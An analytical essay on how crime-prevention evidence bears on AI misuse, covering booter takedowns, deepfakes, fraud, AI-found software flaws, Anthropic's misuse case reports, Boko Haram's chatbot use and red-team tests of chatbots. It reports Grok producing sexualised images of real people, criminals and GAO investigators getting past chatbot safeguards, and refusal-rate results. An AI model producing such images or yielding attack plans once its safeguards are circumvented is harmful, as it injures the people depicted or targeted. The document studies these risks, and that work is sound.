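In a denial-of-service attack, someone floods a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Illegal services called booters sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month, and customers need almost no technical skill. Some customers use booters to knock opponents out of online games, and teenagers have used them to disrupt school exams. Sensors on the internet detect many of the attacks, so researchers can track the effect of police action week by week, which is rarely possible with other crimes.

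In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) analysed several years of attacks with a statistical model that allowed for the underlying trend and the time of year. In October 2016, a popular hacking forum closed its booter section and banned adverts for the services. Customers could still buy attacks if they looked elsewhere, but attacks fell by about 30% for 13 weeks. In December 2018, the FBI seized 15 booter domains and announced three arrests, and attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks.

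APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) concluded from the 2018 operation that seizing booter websites does not help victims. Within three days, one seized service had a new domain among the world's million most visited, and the machines that booters exploit to amplify their attacks stayed online. Collier and colleagues' figures suggest that victims did get some relief, but only for a few months.

A larger operation had a shorter effect. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied what happened after police seized the domains of the 48 largest booters, about half of those operating, in December 2022. More than half of the services returned, in a median of one day, but their new sites had 80–90% fewer visitors. Attacks fell by 20–40% and recovered within about six weeks. Part of the fall may have been seasonal, since attacks often decline around Christmas. Police seized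 13 more domains in May 2023. All of those services returned, in a median of two days, and the seizures had no clear effect on the number of attacks.

Vu and colleagues think new booters may have taken over the customers, or users may have found other services and methods. They also suggest that takedowns may mostly remove people who were not very committed. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a blog post about the study, argues that it would still be a win if booters went from being casual tools for teenagers and gamers to niche services for committed criminals.

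Police can also provoke the people they are trying to deter. After Dutch police led an operation against a booter called Webstresser in April 2018, attacks on targets in the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks. Collier and colleagues attribute the increase to reprisals.

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts to warn people searching for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while those on American targets kept rising. Growth in Britain resumed in August, about two months after the adverts ended. This is a single comparison between two countries, but it fits the theory that offenders respond to the risk they perceive, since the adverts made attacks no harder to carry out. Vu and colleagues report that the campaign, one of the cheapest measures, cost only a few thousand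 pounds and that many users had wrongly believed that using a booter was legal.

### Safeguards as obstacles, AI as a shortcut

Motorcycle thieves could have worn helmets and booter customers could have searched for another site, but many apparently didn't. An AI developer's safeguard can likewise prevent some misuse even if a determined user could get around it. It is most likely to stop people who are curious, impulsive or only half committed.

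But an obstacle that is large for a motorcycle thief may be trivial for someone developing a weapon. A safeguard that takes an hour to get past may discourage someone who wants to send a threatening message, but someone prepared to work on a biological weapon for a year is unlikely to give up over one more hour. To deter that person, a safeguard would have to take weeks to get past, withhold help they can't get elsewhere, or create a real risk of arrest. The evidence on small obstacles is therefore more encouraging about common misuse than about the rare attacks that could kill the most people.

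If difficulty prevents some offences, an AI system that removes an obstacle should lead to offences that would not otherwise have happened. Clarke argues that easy opportunities can even draw in people with no previous inclination to crime. In a study from the 1920s, researchers gave schoolchildren chances to cheat in tests and steal from puzzles, and large numbers did. Booters are a closer parallel to AI because they sell attacks to customers, many of whom lack the technical skill to carry one out themselves. They account for hundreds of thousands of attacks a year. AI tools for making sexual deepfakes may have had a similar effect.

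There is less good evidence about removing obstacles than about adding them. Cheating among schoolchildren is weak evidence about terrorists, and booters grew while internet use and online gaming were also growing, which may explain some of the growth. Clarke also cites the American homicide rate, which in the mid-1980s was eight times that of England and Wales, although most other crime rates were similar. He attributes the gap to the availability of guns, but other differences between the countries could also contribute. Clarke acknowledges that the broader claims about opportunity need stronger evidence.

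A long project complicates the comparison, because it has many stages at which a person can give up. Cornish calls the sequence of stages in an offence its script, and failure at a single stage can end the attempt. Suppose building a weapon takes five stages and half of the people who reach each stage give up there, so that about 3% finish. If an AI system removes the obstacle at one stage, 6% finish. If it removes the obstacles at four stages, half finish, and a safeguard that restores one obstacle cuts that to a quarter. An AI system that helps only with planning would therefore add few finished weapons, but each further stage it made easy would add more than the last. Real stages are unlikely to be equally difficult, so one very hard stage could limit how many people finish, however easy the others become.

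The number of people who attempt an offence depends on how difficult they think it will be. *Situational measures and mechanisms* describes a scheme in three Welsh villages where police persuaded most households to mark their property and publicised this heavily. Burglaries fell, although the real risk to burglars apparently had not increased. AI's reputation could have the opposite effect. If people believe that a chatbot can guide them to a working weapon, more may try to make one, even if the belief is false. Most would fail, but some might hurt people in the attempt or turn to a simpler attack. A developer that exaggerates how much its models can help attackers could therefore prompt more attempts, while a reputation for catching misuse could reduce them.

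The intent rate therefore depends partly on difficulty. A modeller who multiplies a past rate by a larger number of able people assumes that nobody new will be tempted when the work gets easier. Indiscriminate attacks of familiar kinds give a rough idea of how large that error could be. They occur about 0.1 times per million people a year in rich countries, while Righetti's intent rate for epidemic attacks by people without a science degree is 0.01 per million. If an epidemic weapon became as easy to use as a gun and all of those attackers switched to it, the rate would rise about tenfold. Most would probably not switch, but the calculation also leaves out anyone who would attempt only an epidemic and now does nothing because the work is too hard.

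## What happens where motivated offenders are plentiful?

Hardly anyone wants to start an epidemic, but many people would take a stranger's money if they could get away with it, and many would make a fake nude picture of someone they know if it took a few seconds. Effort and a lack of skill, rather than a lack of intent, held these people back, so AI can increase the harm quickly even if intent stays the same.

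### Deepfakes of women and of politicians

A deepfake is a picture, video or recording made or altered with AI to show a real person doing or saying something they never did. In 2019 the Dutch company Deeptrace found nearly 15,000 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic. At the time, making one took many pictures of the victim, a powerful computer and patience. With apps, it now takes one photograph and a few taps.

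Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X discovered that its chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs on request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. The estimate doesn't separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of invented ones. Even if only one in 100 showed a real person, that would be 30,000 images, about twice the number of deepfake videos Deeptrace had found online six years earlier.

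The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse material, found 13 AI-made videos of such abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Its analysts may have become better at finding them, and a few prolific makers may account for many of the videos. But the number of people who want such material can't have grown 260-fold in a year, so most of the rise probably comes from better and easier tools.

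Sexual deepfakes don't seem to require much technical skill any more. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) excluded discussions of AI pornography and non-consensual images from its study of criminal forums, partly because most of these discussions came from low-level hacking forums.

The growth of sexual deepfakes is what the uplift argument predicts when people who gain the ability to make them are about as willing to do so as people who already could. The offender works alone, risks little and may not think of it as a crime. None of this is true of mass killing, so sexual deepfakes are poor evidence about how many people would use an easier weapon. They do show how quickly a rare kind of misuse can become common if difficulty was what kept it rare.

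Political deepfakes have had a different history. Plenty of people want to mislead voters, but they already had an easy method, the cheap fake, which is a misleading picture or recording made without AI. In 2019, for example, millions of people watched a video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi that someone had slowed down so that she seemed drunk. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, examined 78 cases of AI use in elections. Half were not meant to deceive, and the makers of the rest could have produced similar content without AI at little extra cost. The paper also cites a count by the News Literacy Project, an American charity, in which cheap fakes about the 2024 election outnumbered AI fakes by about seven to one.

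AI video has improved a great deal since 2024, so the ratio may have changed. But a better fake must still reach an audience to influence public opinion. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its model, Claude. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, and most of the articles that investigators identified drew little visible response. The operations that reached the most real people had access to state radio or television. Anthropic often finds such operations before they have had time to attract readers, which makes failure look more common than it is. Still, AI made articles cheaper to produce, and producing them does not seem to have been the main obstacle. A sexual deepfake, by contrast, can harm its victim even if only a few acquaintances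 see it.

### Fraud and the cost of conversation

Fraud also has plenty of willing offenders. Americans reported losses of $12.5 billion to the FBI's internet crime complaint centre in 2023 and $16.6 billion in 2024, mostly from fraud. The number of complaints fell slightly, from about 880,000 to 860,000, so the average reported loss rose by more than a third. AI may be helping criminals take more from each victim, but the rise could also reflect a shift towards investment scams, which take large sums with or without AI. The figures also leave out the many victims who never report the crime.

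Dupont and colleagues mention early evidence from Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency payments, that scams using AI tools are much larger and more profitable than other scams. They caution that this may reflect a small group of innovators. The most successful scammers may also be the first to adopt new tools, in which case some of the difference would have existed without them.

AI may help scammers most after the first message. Many scam emails are implausible, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite an explanation by Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft. He argues that scammers write them that way on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but a person has to handle each reply, and that time is wasted if a sceptical victim drops out after a week. If Herley is right, more convincing emails would have been little use to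 scammers, because more sceptics would have replied. If a chatbot handles the conversation, sceptics take up little of the scammers' time, so scammers could pursue people they used to filter out.

In one of Anthropic's cases, a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps and told users that everyone on them was human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. Users paid to keep writing. A person who typed a message every 30 seconds for eight hours a day would send 960 a day, so the studio would have needed about 175 people working every day to write the same number of messages.

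An AI system had taken over most of the labour, but the studio still had to hire people for the parts it couldn't do. It mixed them into the apps, about one for every three AI personas, to make video calls and follow users on social media. These workers reassured users who had begun to doubt that anyone on the app was real.

### Why attackers leave most weaknesses alone

Most people use weak passwords, click on links they shouldn't and put off software updates, yet most of them come to no harm in a given year. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) tries to explain why. Most criminals on the internet don't care whose account they open. They attack a great many people at once, so an attack has to be profitable on average across everyone they try it on. Security experts often assume instead that a system is only as strong as its weakest link, which fits an attacker who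 wants to get into one particular account and will look for whatever opens it.

Florêncio and Herley give the example of people who protect a bank account with their dog's name. Anyone who knew the name could get in, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Suppose, for illustration, that the name opens one account in 1,000 and the thief gets $200 each time, so each name is worth 20 cents on average. If finding each name takes $1 of somebody's time, the thief loses 80 cents per target, or $800,000 on a million targets, even though 1,000 of those accounts are vulnerable.

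Herley (2016) argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that an attacker who preys on ordinary internet users needs either a method whose costs stay low as the number of targets grows or a cheap way to find the few targets worth attacking. Many technically possible attacks have neither, so a threat model that counts every possible attack as likely will produce estimates that are far too high, even where criminals are numerous and willing.

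Attackers also save effort when they choose which software flaws to use. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) start from the large initial effort of developing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a flaw. Their model predicts that attackers will put off developing new exploits while the old ones still work, and that mass attackers will prefer to use only one flaw per version of a program. They tested the model against records of two million attack signatures, the patterns security software uses to recognise attacks.

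This argument differs from the argument that few people want to do harm. It depends on costs, and AI can change costs. If an AI system could find a dog's name for five cents, the thief in the example would make 15 cents per target, or $150,000 from the same million people. The blogger lucavauda, in *Failure got cheap*, summarises a simple model by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that applies the same reasoning to software:

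*value of an exploit = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit*

Suppose each victim is worth $100 to an attacker. An exploit that costs $50,000 to develop pays only if it works on more than 500 victims, which favours attacks on popular software. If the cost falls to $1,000, anything with more than ten victims is worth attacking. Criminals would then have reason to attack programs they had ignored because few people use them, even with no new criminals and no change in what users do.

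### What happened when the number of known flaws doubled

The year 2026 offers a test, because AI has made software flaws much easier to find. Researchers and companies record publicly known flaws in a catalogue called CVE. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for the year by 13 November. The website CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the new entries to people searching for flaws with AI.

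According to VulnCheck, attackers exploit a stable share of flaws, about 1.4%. If the total number of flaws doubles and that share holds, the number exploited also doubles. At 1.4%, the 48,150 flaws of 2025 would include about 670 exploited ones, and the 100,222 of 2026 would include about 1,400.

The share has not been constant. VulnCheck calculates it by dividing the number of flaws it newly learned were under attack in a period, whatever their age, by the number of flaws published in the same period (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). The result fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% from the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose by 45%.

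VulnCheck learned of 495 exploited flaws by the end of June. If the exploited share was still 1.4% in mid-November, the total would have reached about 1,400, so the monthly number would have risen from about 80 to 200 after June. Either attackers have more than doubled their pace, or the 1.4% is an older figure and the share is now lower.

Google's researchers, who keep a separate and much narrower count, found 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). The table compares the monthly averages. Its 2025 figure for VulnCheck comes from VulnCheck (2026).

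| What the count covers | 2025 | 2026 | Monthly average, 2026 compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All published flaws (CVE.ICU) | 48,150 | 97,664 by 14 November | 2.3 times |
| Newly exploited flaws of any age (VulnCheck) | 884 | 495 by the end of June | 1.1 times |
| Flaws disclosed and exploited in the period (Google) | 127 | 141 by the end of August | 1.7 times |

By both counts, attackers are exploiting more flaws than before, but the increase is smaller than the increase in known flaws. This supports Florêncio and Herley's argument. Criminals already had tens of thousands of flaws to choose from and used very few of them, so a larger supply made only a modest difference. Flaws found with AI were no more attractive to attackers, who had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 that Garrity identified.

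The counts may understate the change for several reasons. Attackers often start using a flaw months or years after it is published, so they have had little time to exploit the flaws published in 2026. Attackers have also become faster. In Garrity's data, the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. And a criminal who finds a new flaw with AI has no reason to publish it, so it won't appear in the catalogue until somebody notices the attack.

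A count of exploited flaws is also a poor measure of the number of attacks. In early 2026, a research company's AI agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more were doing so by the seventh day. The flaw still counts only once, the same as a flaw that a single attacker used once.

### What criminals said about AI in 2025

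Even if AI makes more attacks profitable, criminals still have to start using it. Dupont and colleagues looked for signs of this in online forums where criminals trade tools and advice. Working with Flare Systems, which collects posts from such forums, they searched for discussions of AI and its malicious uses between January and July 2025. The search returned 12,707 threads. After discarding the irrelevant ones, they read and coded 163 by hand. These contained 2,264 messages from 1,661 people on 21 forums.

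The most common theme was misusing ordinary products such as ChatGPT, especially getting past their safeguards. Forum members liked models they could run on their own computers, because these had fewer restrictions and nobody could monitor their use, but complained that these models were much weaker than commercial ones. The next most common theme was AI tools made for crime. The researchers found 27 of these, with names such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, but only six came up in more than two threads. Experienced members dismissed many of them as scams or renamed ordinary chatbots.

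Members expressed doubts in about 18% of the discussion. Some thought AI wrote bad code, and others feared that AI companies would pass their conversations to the police. Members were more hopeful about using AI for scams than for writing malware. One pointed out that the people behind successful AI-written malware already "knew their craft". Dupont and colleagues conclude that criminals' use of AI was still at the "experimental curiosity stage".

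Lukošiūtė and Swanda had reached a similar view of phishing in early 2025. They list four things that should encourage attackers to adopt an AI tool: lower costs, the ability to reach more victims, ease of use for beginners, and help getting past defences. AI-written phishing emails seemed to offer all four, yet few attackers appeared to use them.

Forum posts are an imperfect guide to what criminals do. Some posters are undercover security analysts, as Dupont and colleagues acknowledge, and a criminal who has found a profitable use for AI may prefer to keep quiet about it. Successful users could therefore be missing from the threads, and curious or disappointed ones overrepresented. The study also ended in July 2025, and systems that can carry out long tasks by themselves have become more capable since then.

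### One person, 42 targets

Anthropic's cases from December 2025 to August 2026 look very different from the forum discussions. In the spring of 2026, one French-speaking activist used Claude against European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist took about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions, from a company that manages political campaigns. The activist then built a search engine on the dark web where anyone could look up people connected with the targeted movement by name. The campaign ran for a month on stolen access keys, so other customers paid for the AI.

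Other small operations were similarly productive. A Russian-speaking criminal tried and failed to get access to an unreleased Claude model by attacking about 30 AI companies in four days, repeating a method that had worked on an earlier victim. People whom Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software supplier and used it to take data from about 200 of its customers. A group that included two Chinese undergraduates targeted around 50 organisations, and one of its automated processes found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in one month.

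Anthropic concludes that criminals and state-sponsored groups now have access to the same advanced capabilities, and that the main difference between them is "no longer sophistication but intent". If so, intent matters more to a cyber threat model than it used to, because more of the people willing to attack are able to.

Anthropic chose its most notable cases and acknowledges that they aren't typical. Its judgement that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier is plausible, but nobody can observe how the activist would have done without AI. The attackers were not obviously novices. One of the undergraduates had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. The cases are therefore stronger evidence that AI extends what competent attackers can do than that it makes beginners competent. People still chose the targets, decided how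 to make money from the stolen data, and directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

The two sets of evidence are compatible, because a small number of adopters can have a large effect. Suppose a share *a* of attackers adopts AI and each adopter then carries out *k* times as many attacks as before. The total changes by this factor:

*total attacks after ÷ total attacks before = 1 − a + a × k*

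In the theory of innovation that Dupont and colleagues use, the first 2.5% of people to adopt something are called innovators. If 2.5% of attackers use AI and each carries out ten times as many attacks, the total number of attacks rises by 22.5%. If each carries out 40 times as many, the total almost doubles. In the second case, a survey of forums would still find that 39 out of 40 criminals had not adopted AI.

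The effect is larger if the people who adopt AI were already the most active offenders. In the studies of offenders described earlier, the most active 10% committed about 41% of the crimes. If AI tripled the number of crimes those people committed and nobody else changed, total crime would rise by about 82%.

The argument that few attackers will do little harm assumes a limit to what each attacker can do. For most of history, time imposed that limit. Somebody who wanted to attack 42 organisations had to spend years on it or recruit help, and few people were willing to help. When an AI system does most of the work, the number of attacks can grow even if the number of attackers doesn't. Quantitative models of cyber risk therefore include the number of attempts per attacker as a separate factor.

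Criminals still face other limits. Stolen data is worth money only if someone buys it or the victim pays a ransom, and criminals who take money from bank accounts need ways to move it. If every scammer sends ten times as many messages, people will grow more suspicious and each message will earn less. When one person can run a campaign that once took a whole team, a single arrest or account ban may end it. A ban is less effective against someone who has a supply of stolen keys or can run a model on their own computer.

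AI multiplies the number of offences one person can commit most when those offences can be carried out entirely at a computer. It doesn't let a gunman shoot in many places at once. But violent groups also need planners, programmers and researchers, and recruiting them is risky because each recruit might talk or be an informer. An attacker who can give those jobs to an AI system needs fewer accomplices, so a plot that once required an organisation might need only a few people.

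## What have violent extremists and weapons builders done with AI so far?

A group of weapons engineers in northern Yemen used Claude to write the code that steers rockets and missiles instead of hiring software engineers, according to the September 2026 Anthropic report that also describes the cyberattacks above. The group was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic design. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the first one's work.

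The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, because within hours members of the group asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation tools that ran without Claude.

The report covers five other cases involving conventional weapons, two in Russia and three in China. A small Russian team, whose members Anthropic thinks were freelancers, built software for a swarm of attack drones. The software could choose targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval. A Chinese researcher with links to military institutions wrote a program that ranked an enemy's air defences as targets. Midway through the project, the researcher changed the program's standard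 scenario to 12 sites in Taiwan. Another Chinese user produced a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to stop torpedoes. In the remaining two cases, people used Claude to buy restricted goods and to collect intelligence on a foreign weapon.

None of these people chose simple means. But those who developed weapons already had the expertise and hardware, so their cases are evidence of uplift to experts and provide little evidence about novices. Several of them also worked for a state or hoped to sell to one. The scarcity argument is about people who act on their own motives. A government that wants a missile can hire engineers who have no wish to hurt anybody, so the rarity of violent individuals does little to limit state programmes.

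### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed evidence on a terrorist group's use of AI comes from a study of Boko Haram, whose two rival factions have fought the Nigerian state for years. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy based the study mainly on 57 interviews with 27 former members (Mohammed, 2026, *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*).

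Accounts of the study give different dates for the interviews. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. The later dates seem more likely, because former members described training sessions that continued into 2025. Either way, most of what they described involved models much weaker than those available in late 2026.

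Former members told Juelich that both factions used AI before, during and after attacks (summarised in HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*). The factions used chatbots to identify captured military equipment, repair weapons, improve bombs, adjust tactics and work out why an attack had failed. The former members named six products, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Each faction had a specialist unit that managed accounts and subscriptions, queried the chatbots and passed the answers to commanders. Ordinary fighters generally had no access.

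One former fighter said the group used to send 200 men into an attack and once lost 60 of them, but learned with AI's help that sending 20 sometimes made more sense. If 20 fighters can do the work of 200, the same force could in principle mount ten attacks instead of one. Each fighter could take part in more attacks, much as AI lets one cybercriminal attack more targets.

AI skills spread through personal contact, much as suicide bombing had. Between 2023 and 2025, foreign operatives, some linked to Islamic State, travelled to the camps to teach selected commanders, and 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. The operatives also supplied laptops and gave advice when a chatbot refused a request. The first training came within about 13 months of ChatGPT's release, so an organisation with the right contacts can evidently adopt AI quickly. A lone actor can use the same chatbot but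 has no such contacts to ask for help when it refuses a request.

Some former Boko Haram members were open to mass-casualty weapons. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, the group had considered them in the past, but its use of AI remained conventional. This is some of the best evidence so far for the relative-cost argument, because Boko Haram had territory, money, trained AI users and at least some interest in deadlier weapons, yet it used AI to make its bombs, guns and small units more effective.

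Another possibility is that Boko Haram would have used AI for more than this if the models had been better. Anthropic considers even its 2025 models well short of giving a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research, so a group that asked about biological weapons in 2024 might have received little of use and gone back to explosives. The interviews can't show whether Boko Haram was unwilling to do more with AI or unable to.

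They also don't show how much difference AI made. HSToday notes that the study doesn't measure the improvement or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Former members said their bombs became more powerful and their attacks better coordinated, but foreign operatives were arriving in the same years and may have brought combat experience as well as laptops. Former members may sincerely credit the chatbot with improvements that came partly from the operatives who installed it. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* points out that the fighters also had the internet and other militants' expertise to draw on.

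Extremists elsewhere appear to be using AI in similar ways, although the evidence is thinner. The German broadcaster DW reports that researchers believe JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate based in Mali, has used AI to help modify drones. It also describes extremists who share the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) presents Boko Haram's use of AI as only the start. That is plausible, since the trainers came from outside Nigeria and could teach other groups too.

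### Plots in Europe and North America

In October 2026, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, published *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*. The report counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI, but it analyses twelve violent plots, so the total is best read as about a dozen. It covers only operational use, meaning that AI helped someone prepare an act of violence. It leaves out people who only made or spread propaganda with AI, although many militants and sympathisers do this.

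In late August 2026, Canadian police arrested a teenager in Montreal on suspicion of planning to attack a school. They allege that the teenager used AI in "the potential planning of an attack" but have released few details.

Other lists are longer because their criteria are looser. Tech Against Terrorism, a London organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet, keeps a tracker of public cases in which AI acted as an operational assistant. In July, its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) put the total at more than 30 cases, linked to more than 70 deaths. The tracker includes mass violence as well as terrorism. The deaths occurred in cases where someone had used AI, but the victims might have died anyway.

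The attacks analysts most often cite involved familiar weapons. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, discusses the bombings of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas and a clinic in Palm Springs, a stabbing at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, and a knife attack in Tira, Israel. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) adds a deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. Members of a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand.

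Three of these five attacks were bombings, a much larger share than among European or American plots in general. Someone who wants to build a bomb has much more to ask a chatbot than someone planning a knife attack, so bombings would be overrepresented among AI-assisted attacks even if AI changed nobody's choice of weapon. Five well-known cases are also too few to establish a pattern.

The plotters' requests were also mostly ordinary. In an article republished by Small Wars Journal (2025), Broekaert and Webber describe a database of plots and attacks in 2025 whose perpetrators used AI for planning. Some wanted to learn about explosives or how to avoid detection. Others made pictures of the planned attack or asked for step-by-step advice. Extremists have long looked for such advice in forums and messaging apps, and Broekaert and Webber see the chatbot as an addition to those sources.

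Broekaert and Webber report a notable rise in such cases during 2025. Many more people were using chatbots by then, so some increase was likely even if AI had no effect on violence. Police may also have become more likely to check suspects' chatbot histories and mention them publicly.

#### How many cases go unrecorded?

A dozen plots is a small share of the total. At its 2025 rate, the European Union alone would have had about 80 attacks, including failed and foiled ones, in the 22 months that ICCT covers, and ICCT's area also includes North America and the rest of Europe. But a case reaches the record only if somebody discovers the AI use and makes it public:

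*recorded cases = plots × share of plotters who use AI × share of those cases in which police find out × share police make public*

Suppose 200 people each planned an attack and 60 of them (30%) used AI. If police discovered the AI use in 40% of those 60 cases and made half of their findings public, the public record would show 12 cases. If police discovered it only 20% of the time, the same 12 cases would imply 120 users. The same record could therefore mean that 30% of the plotters used AI or that 60% did.

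Police may have trouble getting records of a suspect's conversations with a chatbot. HSToday's *The Counterterrorism Threat Blind Spot* argues that chatbot companies hold these records, but that counterterrorism authorities have no established legal framework for accessing them. Police may find the conversations on the suspect's phone or laptop, unless the suspect has deleted them.

The definition of terrorism also affects the count. *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (Cook, 2026) describes young people who have no clear ideology and commit violence to gain status in online communities. Europol keeps no statistics on them, because countries define this violence differently and may treat it as ordinary crime. In the Finnish case, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls and wrote that he wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting". About a third of the people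 arrested in the European Union on suspicion of terrorism in 2025 were under 18. People that age probably turn to chatbots for most things. If so, AI will appear in more cases whether or not it makes attacks easier.

A rough comparison suggests that people who would have been violent anyway, using a popular new product, could also account for the recorded cases. By the earlier estimate, 500 million chatbot users would include about 50 attackers a year by coincidence, or 75 over 18 months. Tech Against Terrorism's count of about 30 cases is well below that, even if all of them fell in the 18 months before July 2026. The comparison is rough because the tracker covers the whole world and includes only public cases.

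### Scientists whose purpose is unclear

The five biological cases Anthropic describes are harder to interpret because scientists used Claude for work that could help medicine or harm people. All of the scientists were in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. To Anthropic's knowledge, no company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its own products for biological weapons.

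| Subject of the research | Possible benefit | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| How chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spreads and evades immunity | Vaccines and treatments | Safeguards blocked a grant application, but Claude later edited research documents |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Early warning of dangerous natural strains | Helped plan studies, analyse data and edit text |
| How relatives of smallpox evade immunity | Weakening the virus | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
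| Animal venoms | Painkillers and antidepressants | Helped build a catalogue of molecules and a tool to improve them |
| Toxins and a viral protein | New medicines | Helped with computer-based redesign and progress reports |

Some details were suspicious. The chikungunya application seemed to come from civilian researchers, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. The toxin researcher asked Claude to keep descriptions vague in reports to a national research programme. But secrecy can also have innocent explanations. Scientists in a country without legal access to Claude have reason to hide that they used it, even for harmless research, and researchers often conceal details from competitors.

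Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm, but it notes that thousands of researchers in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive work. A scientist's own intentions may therefore reveal little about a project's purpose. The company separately checked 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversary states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

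Claude's help varied with the model. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks with only Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which were among Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judges that the uplift was limited and mostly clerical. The smallpox-related application came from the much stronger Opus 5, and the safeguards didn't block it, partly because the stated aim was to make a virus less dangerous. None of the five cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable and the Mythos models.

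All five cases involved working scientists, several of them with state support, and none is known to have involved a terrorist group or a violent loner. A modeller who counted these researchers as would-be bioterrorists would raise the intent rate by including people who may want to cure diseases. But their work may carry risks that the intent rate does not cover. A government could turn the results into a weapon, and Anthropic also mentions the possibility of damaging laboratory accidents, which require no attacker.

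Anthropic selected its most notable cases, so it would probably have included a terrorist trying to start an epidemic if it had found one. The absence of such a case is only mild evidence that these users are rare among its customers. The company might withhold a case while police investigated, and a novice whose request was refused at once might leave too little behind for a case study.

### Tests show what attackers could get

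Several organisations have tested whether chatbots will help an attacker. Tech Against Terrorism sent almost 2,500 prompts, based on real terrorist uses, to 27 models. The models fully refused 57% of the time. About a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. That figure describes responses, but some later accounts apply it to chatbots. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that about a third of chatbots might help, and ICCT makes a similar statement. In further results released in October, three in five models failed Tech Against Terrorism's safety test, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

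The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or getting guns. The low refusal rate may matter little for knives, since most knife attacks already succeed. It is more worrying for chemical weapons, because past chemical attacks seem to have been rare more for lack of ability than for lack of willingness.

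In a more realistic test in spring 2026, staff of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that each product gave them a feasible attack plan in under 12 hours. Two plans involved a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and two involved attacks on the electricity grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. Safeguards responded in every case, but the investigators got past them. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

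According to GAO, the information "wasn't new", but putting it together would otherwise have taken weeks or months. If planning really took that long, some people would lose interest before finishing, and a tool that produced a plan in an afternoon would keep more of them going. But most of the violent attacks in the earlier data needed no such plan. Someone who stabs strangers near home doesn't need a list of targets or a timetable. Saving time on planning matters more for an attack on infrastructure, where the attacker has to learn what to damage and where it is.

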